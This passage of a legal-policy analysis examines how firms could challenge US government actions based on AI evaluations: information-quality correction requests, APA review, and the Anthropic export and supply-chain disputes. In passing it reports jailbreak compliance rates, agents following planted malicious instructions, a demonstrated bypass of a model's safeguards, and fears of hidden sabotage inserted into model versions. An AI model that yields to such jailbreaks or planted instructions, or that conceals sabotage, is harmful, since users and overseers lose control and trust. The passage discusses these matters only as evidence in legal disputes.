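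The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) define quality as encompassing utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility means usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Integrity means security against tampering. Objectivity requires the agency to present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and requires the information itself to be accurate, reliable and unbiased. "Reliable" here has the broad sense that courts give it. The definitions do not mention construct validity, but a score that measures memory would fail the accuracy requirement if its publisher presented it as a measure of hacking skill.

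Stricter rules apply to "influential" information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must generally be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the analysis. OMB requires only that reanalysing the original data by the same methods give a similar result, not that anyone repeat the experiment. If an outsider re-marked the transcripts of Model A's 100 attempts and again counted 53 successes, the score would be reproducible in this sense, even if a new run gave 48.

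When confidentiality rules out public access, as it would for secret test questions, an agency still has to disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. It also has to run and document especially rigorous robustness checks. OMB suggests letting a qualified outsider redo the analysis under the same duty of confidentiality, and cites a reanalysis of two air-pollution studies as a precedent. An agency could use the same arrangement for live benchmark tasks.

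Independent peer review creates a rebuttable presumption that information is objective. A separate OMB bulletin requires peer review of influential scientific information before publication. It sets further requirements for "highly influential" assessments, which are those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. A federal report explaining why a certain score indicates that an AI model is dangerous could easily qualify. An April 2019 OMB memorandum tightened the system again. It treats information as influential when it is a principal basis for a federal decision, and it gives agencies 120 days to answer a request for correction unless the requester agrees to wait longer.

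A finding can also become influential after publication. In OMB's example, agencies publish five studies without a particular policy in mind, and two years later one agency proposes a major regulation based on them. That agency must first check whether the results are reproducible. If they aren't, it can rely on them only if it meets the rules on transparency and robustness checks.

### The order on "gold standard science"

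President Trump added further requirements on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, collaborative across disciplines, designed so that hypotheses can be proved false, subject to unbiased peer review, and free of conflicts of interest. It also requires openness about error and uncertainty, scepticism about findings and assumptions, and acceptance of negative results. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions, including for national security.

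A testing specialist could turn most of this list into a good protocol for an AI benchmark.

The order is enforced only within the executive branch. The White House science office issued guidance, and each agency head designates a senior appointee to oversee the handling of alleged violations, which can lead to a correction or to discipline for staff. Like most executive orders, this one creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

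Supporters point to research that other scientists could not replicate and to agencies that relied on worst-case assumptions. One of the order's examples is a federal assessment of the lobster fishery's effect on right whales, which the D.C. Circuit had rejected as too pessimistic. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. They largely accepted reproducibility and peer review as ideals, but feared that political appointees would use them to suppress or punish inconvenient findings.

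The critics' worry about enforcement is well founded, because any real study falls short of at least one of the nine ideals, and an appointee can choose which shortfalls to pursue. With AI tests, the pressure could come from either side. For example, an appointee who wanted fewer restrictions on American companies could reject an alarming score because the testers had run the model only twice, yet accept a reassuring score based on one run.

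### A request against the DeepSeek evaluation

The most obvious target for these rules is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Commerce Secretary said the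 report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

A challenge would matter for developers other than DeepSeek, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the Center later published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

Under NIST's procedure, the requester must be someone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information. An American software firm that built a product on the DeepSeek model and lost customers because of the report would qualify. The firm has to identify the information, explain how the information affects it, and state which standard the information fails and why. The firm also carries the burden of proof.

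| Standard | What it would require of the evaluation | What the firm would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity (substance) | Sound statistical and research methods | The testers gave the models unequal conditions, for example by running one without the safety filters that its users would normally have |
| Objectivity (presentation) | Complete results in a proper context | The headline comparison does not warn that results from simulated tasks may not carry over to a real product |
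| NIST's uncertainty policy | A quantitative statement of uncertainty with most measurement results | The ratio of 12 has no margin of error |
| Utility | Enough background for the public to use the result | Readers cannot tell whether "20% more tasks" means a relative gain or percentage points |
| Integrity | Protection from tampering | Nothing, unless the firm has evidence that somebody altered the results |
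| Reproducibility (only if influential) | Enough detail for an independent reanalysis | The private benchmarks need a confidential reanalysis or documented robustness checks |

The firm would have to find these faults in the full report, because the announcement is a press release and NIST's rules exclude press releases about information it has published elsewhere. The firm would then have to prove the faults. A complaint about missing margins of error, for instance, would fail if the report already gave them.

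The complaint about margins of error could matter for the ratio of 12. In a hypothetical test with 100 hijacking attacks on each side, suppose the DeepSeek agent followed 12 and the American agents followed one. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 90. With 1,000 attacks on each side and the same rates, it would run from about 6 to 23. The firm would do better to challenge the set-up of the jailbreaking test than its margins of error, because even with 100 requests per side, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 8%.

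NIST reported that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber. This figure needs only a clarification, because "20%" could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the DeepSeek model solved 50 tasks in 100, the best American model solved more than 60 on the first reading and more than 70 on the second.

NIST could try to dismiss the request without addressing any of this, because its guidelines exclude scientific publications, findings and reports by its employees. The firm would reply that the exclusion is for researchers publishing as academics do, and that under OMB's rules it no longer applies when an agency presents the work as its official position. An announcement in the agency's name, with a Cabinet secretary drawing the policy lesson, is good evidence that NIST presented the work that way.

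The status of "influential" would be harder to establish. NIST says it doesn't expect to publish influential scientific information because it is not a regulator, and it said much the same in 2013, long before it had a centre for testing AI. That reasoning no longer fits, because OMB's definition covers important private decisions as well as regulations, and the announcement warns application developers about the risks of using DeepSeek's models. But each agency may define "influential" for its own work, and a cautious official would probably keep NIST's current position.

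The firm could also cite Executive Order 14303, which includes a policy against conflicts of interest. The Center is the American AI industry's main contact in government and is charged with advancing American leadership, and it also grades that industry's foreign competitors. These roles do not make its figures wrong, but the order's policy gives the Center a reason to invite outside review.

The division that published the evaluation decides the request, usually within 60 days. It must respond point by point to the arguments about data quality. If it denies the request, the firm has 30 days to appeal to NIST's Associate Director for Laboratory Programs, who must exclude everyone involved in the first decision. Neither stage includes a hearing.

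No request to correct one of the Center's evaluations appears to have become public, but the procedure is in use at NIST. On 7 May 2025 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2025) asked NIST, in *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, to correct a status report on encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2025) replied 89 days later, on 4 August. HHS (2026), the federal health department, took longer with a request from an animal-research watchdog, writing on the 120th day that it was still reviewing the request.

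### Why courts rarely enforce the rules

A requester who loses the appeal has almost no further recourse. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the salt industry's trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged federal statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and sought data from the trial behind those statements. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that they had no standing, meaning no injury of a kind a court could remedy. It reasoned that the Act orders OMB to write guidelines but gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness.

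For a few years the D.C. Circuit seemed to leave open whether the Information Quality Act gave private parties any rights. In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), a cigar company wanted the Department of Agriculture to correct the data used to calculate its share of a levy on the tobacco industry. The trial judge had said that the Act gave the company no rights. The appeals court ruled against the company on the narrower ground that OMB's guidelines exclude adjudications, in which an agency decides a particular party's rights or duties. Then, in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015), a dispute about which areas had failed an ozone standard, the court adopted the broader view that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties".

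The Ninth Circuit also ruled on a narrow ground in *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015). A former drug-company executive wanted the Justice Department to correct a press release about his fraud conviction, and the court accepted that press releases fall outside the rules. The courts in both *Prime Time* and *Harkonen* deferred to OMB's reading of the Act. After *Loper Bright*, judges must interpret statutes themselves, so a challenger could contest those exclusions again. The government would answer that Congress expressly left the guidelines to OMB.

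The challenger's best textual argument is that Congress said affected persons may "seek and obtain" correction, and "obtain" would add nothing if agencies never had to correct anything. Courts have not accepted this argument, because Congress addressed those words to OMB.

In the D.C. Circuit case *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023), NIST defended its refusal to correct its finding that fire brought down a third building at the World Trade Center. The campaigners who sued blamed explosives and had spent several hundred thousand dollars on a rebuttal study. The court held that neither the Act nor its guidelines entitle anyone to information, that money spent on a rebuttal did not create an injury, and that a judge can order an agency to do only what the law requires. The decision is unpublished and the claim was a fringe one, but the reasoning would apply equally to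 a careful criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation.

A court might still review the conclusion an agency draws from its science. *Deeper Judicial Scrutiny Needed for Agencies' Use of Science* (Raul and Zampa, 2002) discusses a case in which challengers relied on the APA and the D.C. Circuit reviewed the government's listing of dioxin as a "known" human carcinogen.

### What a request can still achieve

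A request for correction can embarrass an agency into fixing an error even if it never reaches court. NIST posts requests and responses on its website, and agencies report the complaints they receive to OMB. At the Department of War, which includes the NSA, staff must also share a draft response with OMB before they send it. An official may choose to add a missing margin of error to a ratio rather than defend the omission to a White House office.

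The larger benefit comes if the government later acts on the evaluation. Suppose the Commerce Department proposed to bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek's models and cited the Center's figures. Under NIST's procedure, the agency treats a request that arrives during a comment period as a comment on the proposal and answers it in the final decision. A court reviewing that decision under *State Farm* would see both the objection and the answer. If the agency had ignored a specific and important fault, the challenger could rely on *Ohio v. EPA* without needing a right under the Information Quality Act. A firm that had filed its request a year earlier should resubmit it as a comment, so that nobody can dispute that it is in the administrative record.

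The information-quality rules do not apply to the classified scores under Executive Order 14409, because they cover only information that an agency distributes to the public. OMB's definition excludes sharing between agencies. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a small federal body, states in *Information Quality* that the Act does not apply to information whose disclosure the law restricts for security. If the NSA gave a score only to the developer and other officials, there would be no public information to correct under these rules.

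Announcing the designation might not change that, because the government could do it in a press release or treat the finding as an adjudication about one company, and the rules exclude both. OMB said it excluded adjudications because the parties already have well-established safeguards and a chance to contest the result. The order gives a developer facing a secret benchmark no such chance. The developer would have a better case if the NSA published a report explaining its threshold, because the duty to disclose methods and document robustness checks could then apply. An agency that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to publish nothing.

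## Which AI threshold decisions a court can review

A developer that can't use the information-quality rules to challenge a classified score might sue under the APA and argue that the designation was arbitrary. The judge would first decide whether the court can review the designation at all. The APA allows review of an agency's final actions, unless a statute rules out review or leaves the decision wholly to the agency. If the developer fails on any of these points, the case ends without the court considering whether the test measures hacking ability.

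In 1993 EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco companies sued, and five years later a federal judge in North Carolina cancelled the core of EPA's report, criticising its choice of studies and its switch from a 95% to a 90% confidence level. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), the Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the judge was right about the science. The report imposed no legal duties, so the companies could not challenge it in court, no matter how many employers and local governments restricted smoking because of it.

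### Decisions by agencies and by the President

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts challenged the Commerce Department's decision to count federal staff posted abroad as residents of their home states in the census. The state had lost a seat in the House of Representatives as a result. The Supreme Court rejected its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) because the President, who is not an agency, sends the final census figures to Congress. Courts could still decide whether the count violated the Constitution.

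President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, but the order gives the determination to the Director of the NSA, which is an agency. The developer's position would be weaker if White House staff chose the covered models, because courts do not usually treat staff as an agency if they only advise the President.

Even when the President gives an order, a company can sue the agencies that carry it out. On 27 February 2026 the President told every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Department of War and eight civilian agencies that had cut ties with Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President lacked the power to give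 the order, because the company had supported it only with passing references.

### Decisions with legal consequences

Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised that an irrigation project threatened two species of fish and suggested minimum water levels. This was formally only advice, but following it protected the agency that ran the project from penalties for harming the fish. The Supreme Court held that the advice had legal consequences and let ranchers and irrigation districts challenge it.

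A "covered frontier model" designation would probably count as a finished decision, but it has no obvious legal consequences. A developer can refuse the government access without breaking any rule, and gains no known immunity by agreeing. The developer could argue that refusing is risky, given the export controls on Anthropic, but *Flue-Cured* suggests that practical pressure is not enough to make the designation reviewable.

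Judge Lin ruled that a court could review a decision announced on social media. About an hour after the President's order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no authority to do this, and argued that he could not have meant it. Lin held that the post was final agency action because it announced an unqualified ban and implied that contractors who ignored it would lose work. Otherwise, she reasoned, an agency could avoid review by exceeding its powers. But she found no final action by five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had finished deciding. An official who asks a developer to hold back a release "for now" might avoid review for the same reason.

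If the government attached consequences to the label, for example by refusing to buy covered models whose developers had denied it access, the developer could challenge those consequences. It could also invoke section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Lin applied that section to the agencies that had cut ties with Anthropic. An official who blocked a release could not claim authority from the executive order, because under section 3(c) the order authorises no mandatory licence.

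The order's disclaimer of enforceable rights would stop a developer from suing to enforce the order's own terms, such as the 30-day limit on government access. But it does not remove rights under the APA, because a President cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

### Excluded and discretionary decisions

When Congress wrote exceptions for military authority and foreign affairs into the APA, far fewer agencies dealt with security threats than do now (Donohue 2026, *The National Security Administrative State*). Other statutes add their own exclusions. One of the two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic, 10 U.S.C. 3252, bars court review of action "under such authority" when the government limits disclosure of its determination. An article in Lawfare argued that the bar may protect only the decision to keep information secret. In California, the government filed its whole record publicly.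 If Congress attached a similar clause to AI designations and courts read it broadly, officials could avoid review by keeping their reasons secret.

No such clause is known to cover designations under Executive Order 14409. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to see the government's review framework, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government has not named any statute as the framework's basis. But without a statute, a court may have no standard for judging the NSA's decision.

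The APA's provisions for judicial review do not cover decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a statute let the CIA's Director dismiss staff whenever he deemed it "necessary or advisable" in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that this left judges no standard to apply, so a dismissed employee could not bring an APA claim. He could still argue that the dismissal was unconstitutional. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's Director similar freedom, since it does not specify which cyber capabilities are dangerous enough to meet the threshold.

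A court might be able to enforce a numerical threshold. If the NSA's threshold is 50 and it designates a model that scored 47, a judge can see the error without knowing anything about hacking. The government would reply that the threshold is internal guidance. Challenging the choice of 50 would be harder still, because there is no statutory aim to compare it with. Enforcing a description such as "state-of-the-art" would be almost as hard as challenging that choice.

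Someone who wanted the NSA to designate a model it had passed over would have a harder time getting a court to review the decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

### How judges handle classified evidence

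If Congress made designation compulsory and allowed review, the judge could read the classified tasks and scores in private, without the developer or its lawyers present. Courts have long reviewed listings of foreign terrorist organisations this way. In a 2001 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold its classified evidence from the group, but held that officials should normally give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before they decide. In August 2026 it applied the same rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

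Under *Paul v. Davis*, damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process rights. Lin applied the "stigma-plus" rule, which also requires the loss of a legal right or benefit, such as the chance to compete for government contracts. A developer might struggle to show even reputational damage, because the label implies that its model is among the most capable in the world.

Private review by a judge is a poor way to find faults in a test. If the agency set its threshold using one attempt per task and then allowed Model A ten, the developer's expert would notice at once, but the judge might not. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that officials who froze a charity's assets should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. A summary of a benchmark could include the number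 of attempts, the tools and how much results varied between runs without revealing any task. Unlike a charity accused of funding terrorism, the developer could also test its own model and submit the results.

### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the President signed the order, the government acted against two models based on a disputed test. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. Citing national security, the department ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, which Protect Democracy says took 90 minutes.

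The evidence was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

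Anthropic disputed how much the demonstration proved. It said the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about these before Fable 5's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them.

One successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails or whether an attacker would gain anything that other models do not already offer. In ordinary APA review, the comparison with GPT-5.5 would be Anthropic's best argument, because the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Commerce would have to explain why it treated the models differently or show that the bypass was more serious than Anthropic claimed.

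Anthropic probably could not have forced Commerce to do so. The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, action under that Act is exempt from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect, and no court can review whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious.

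A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, but the standard is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a textile company claimed that the Act did not let Commerce restrict exports to foreign firms over human rights abuses. The company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit, and the court thought it unlikely to succeed.

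Anthropic's best argument of this kind would be that using a model over the internet is not an "export". Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that the existing rules cover such use. After *Loper Bright*, a judge in an ordinary case would decide that question without deferring to Commerce. Under the *Changji Esquel* standard, the same doubt helps the government, because a challenger must show that the government violated a clear limit.

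Anthropic would also still have been able to bring constitutional claims. It could have argued that it was entitled to notice before losing the use of its own product, or that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Judges in constitutional cases can often look beyond the administrative record, so they might have considered Hegseth's public celebration of the export controls. Weak test evidence might then matter indirectly, by suggesting that the stated reason was not the real one.

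Commerce first let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all controls on both models on 30 June. Protect Democracy's account mentions no lawsuit over the directive. A lawsuit could hardly have ended the controls much sooner, since they lasted 18 days and Anthropic had waited 17 days for an emergency order in its dispute with the Pentagon. A court might still hear such a case after the controls ended if Commerce was likely to impose them again, but it could not restore the weeks the company had lost.

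### Two rulings on Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon dispute was about contract terms. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it thought the model was too unreliable for those uses. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, where Congress had assigned all challenges to that type of designation.

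Lin cancelled the first designation on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second 2–1 on 25 September, in an opinion by Judge Katsas (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
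| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Evidence | No articulable basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" for finding a risk |
| Milder measures | The record showed no real consideration of them | The Secretary could choose a clean break |
| Notice after the decision | Violated due process | Lawful, because the department had to act quickly |

The government's whole analysis in the California case was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

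Anthropic's technical staff replied that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, but the record contained no explanation of why the department's tests would miss it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

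Lin found that the government's explanation contradicted the evidence, which is one of the *State Farm* grounds, and that its reasons appeared to be a pretext. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but said that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of a reason to expect sabotage.

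The D.C. Circuit majority considered many of the same facts under the broader law. It relied on the fact that Anthropic openly shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version and had refused to allow some lawful uses, so it did not need to find that the company might secretly sabotage anything. Anthropic's lack of access to installed models made little difference, because the department would eventually need newer ones. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

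Judge Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Her textual argument is strong. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority, for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind.

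The rulings are harder to reconcile on notice. Five weeks after *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that urgency let the department exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. It also held that any breach of the law's notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic had since replied without changing the Secretary's mind. Lin had found no urgency and refused to assume that an earlier reply would have made no difference. A developer that could have pointed out a marking error before its designation would much prefer Lin's approach, because officials find it easier to correct a draft finding than to withdraw a public one.

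Neither case depended on a benchmark score. Lin relied on the department's practice of testing each version, not on any test result. She did not have to decide how often such tests miss a hidden change, because the government had not answered Anthropic's evidence that the tests were good enough. In the D.C. Circuit, the government could rely on undisputed facts. If Congress let officials designate any model that a developer could adapt for hacking, the officials might also never need a valid test, because almost any capable model would qualify.

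On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, it would normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders the case.

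Lin's judgment also has critics, including the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the D.C. Circuit. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. The government had already appealed Lin's March emergency order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

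### Protect Democracy's suit for the framework

Anthropic learned the basis for its designation only after it sued. Competitors and customers affected by the White House framework know much less, because the government has shown the framework only to selected companies. On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with four federal bodies for the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It sued the four bodies in Washington on 1 September, alleging that they had produced nothing.

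The complaint argues that secret rules prevent ordinary accountability, and that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." This argument is stronger when applied to outsiders than to developers. A developer that receives a designation knows about it and can describe it to a judge, even without knowing the reasons. But a software firm that never becomes a trusted partner may not know that anyone considered it, or which official decided.

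A FOIA suit avoids most of the obstacles to APA review, because anyone can request records without showing that an agency took final action. To withhold the framework, the government could claim that it reveals internal deliberations or companies' confidential information. The first claim would be weak, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the exemption for deliberations does not protect the rules an agency actually applies. The framework is also unclassified, though a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

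Protect Democracy says it does not want the classified benchmark or threshold. Even if it wins, the public would learn who takes part and on what terms, but not how the NSA tests a model or why it chose its threshold. The group asked for a fast decision because developers release new models every few weeks or months. Six weeks after the group sued, the framework was still unpublished.

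## Who would bring a challenge, and what they could win

Nobody appears to have sued a government yet over a threshold decision that rests on an AI score, so any account of the likely challengers is a forecast. The nearest case came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer. On 23 June 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the San Jose company builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and has developers in Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and it also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

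Legion mainly argued that no statute let Commerce issue the directive, and that Congress has to speak clearly before an agency can claim a power of such importance (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). A judge could have accepted both arguments without considering whether the jailbreak showed that Fable 5 was dangerous. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no court has answered.

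### Standing

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged decision caused and that the court can probably remedy. A developer whose model an agency has designated will rarely have trouble showing this. Other plaintiffs must argue that the agency's treatment of the developer led to their own loss, and that the developer would act differently if the court overturned the decision.

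The Supreme Court made that argument easier for businesses in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). Fuel producers had challenged EPA's approval of California rules that required car makers to sell more electric vehicles. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the producers had not proved that car makers would build more petrol cars without the rules. The Supreme Court reversed 7–2, holding that judges may use "commonsense economic principles" to predict what car makers would do, without expert evidence. As Dewey (2025) notes in *Quick Take*, even "one dollar" of extra revenue would be enough to remedy the producers' harm.

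California had damaged its own case by predicting, when it defended the rules, that demand for petrol would fall substantially. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it justified a designation by saying that it would keep most people from using a model for a month. The agency would then find it hard to deny that the model's customers lose something.

The Court gave the example of a hot-dog maker, who could sue if the government banned hot dogs in stadiums. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and Kennedy (2025), in *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing*, ask whether the bun maker could sue too, and find no clear answer. A cloud company that sells access to Model A is in much the same position as the hot-dog maker. A law firm that rents software from a company that builds on Model A is closer to the bun maker, so it would be wise to bring evidence of its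 losses.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe it, but said they might have to treat patients who suffered complications. Their associations said they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against it. The Supreme Court unanimously found the doctors' predictions too speculative to give them standing, and held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a decision. A nonprofit that paid for its own tests of a model the agency had cleared would face the same objection.

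A plaintiff with standing must also be among the people Congress allowed to sue. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025). The FDA had refused to authorise some flavoured e-cigarettes, and the maker sued with a Texas shop and a Mississippi association of petrol stations and convenience stores. The FDA argued that only the maker could sue. The Court disagreed 7–2, because the law gave the right to sue to "any person adversely affected" and the shops had lost the chance to sell the product. The Court reads similar words in the Administrative Procedure Act just as broadly.

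The FDA also pointed out that shops might be unable to see the maker's confidential application. The Court replied that Congress had not limited the right to sue to whoever had the most information. Model A's customers could therefore probably sue without having seen the test transcripts, though they would struggle to prove a marking error. Congress could still exclude them by limiting review under an AI statute to "the developer", just as the same tobacco law lets only the holder of an approval challenge its withdrawal.

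Time limits are looser than they once were. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. The Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing under the APA runs from the plaintiff's injury, not from the date of the rule. A company founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a threshold adopted in 2027. But the company would have to attack the decision mostly on the 2027 record, which would contain no evidence that later models had made the benchmark too easy. A better plan would be to petition the agency for a new threshold and sue if it refused. Some statutes set much shorter limits that start when the agency acts, and *Corner Post* did not change those.

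### The likely challengers

The table assumes that designation delays a release by a month, as in the example of Model A, and that courts can review it.

| Challenger | Injury | Legal hook | Argument about validity | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of Model A | A month's delay and the cost of giving access | APA challenge to the designation | The agency set the threshold for one attempt per task, then allowed ten | Its own test records may support the score |
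| Trade association | Its members' delays and compliance costs | APA challenge to the general threshold, on members' behalf | Nobody has compared the tasks with real attacks | It cannot easily dispute one model's score without that member's records |
| Rival developer | Sales lost to a similar model that the agency cleared | APA challenge as a competitor | The benchmark misses what the cleared model does well | It may only want to burden a competitor |
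| Customers and cloud firms | Lost revenue, or a contract they cannot use | APA challenge as persons adversely affected | The agency tested the model without the safeguards in the version they buy | They have not seen the test, and the developer may settle without them |
| Firms refused early access | Competitors get a head start | APA challenge to the choice of partners | A hacking score is no guide to which firms can be trusted with the model | The developer, not an official, may have made the choice |
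| State government | Its hospitals lose a useful model, or spend more on defence against a cleared one | APA challenge, or a petition for a stricter rule | The tasks leave out attacks on public services | Courts are wary of indirect costs to state budgets |
| Public-interest group | Its members face a higher risk of attack | APA challenge to a lenient threshold | The low score reflects weak elicitation | The harm depends on unknown criminals in the future |

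A trade association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued, the case relates to the association's purpose, and the court does not need individual members to take part. The last condition is much easier to meet in a challenge to an industry-wide threshold of 50 than in a dispute over whether Model A really scored 53.

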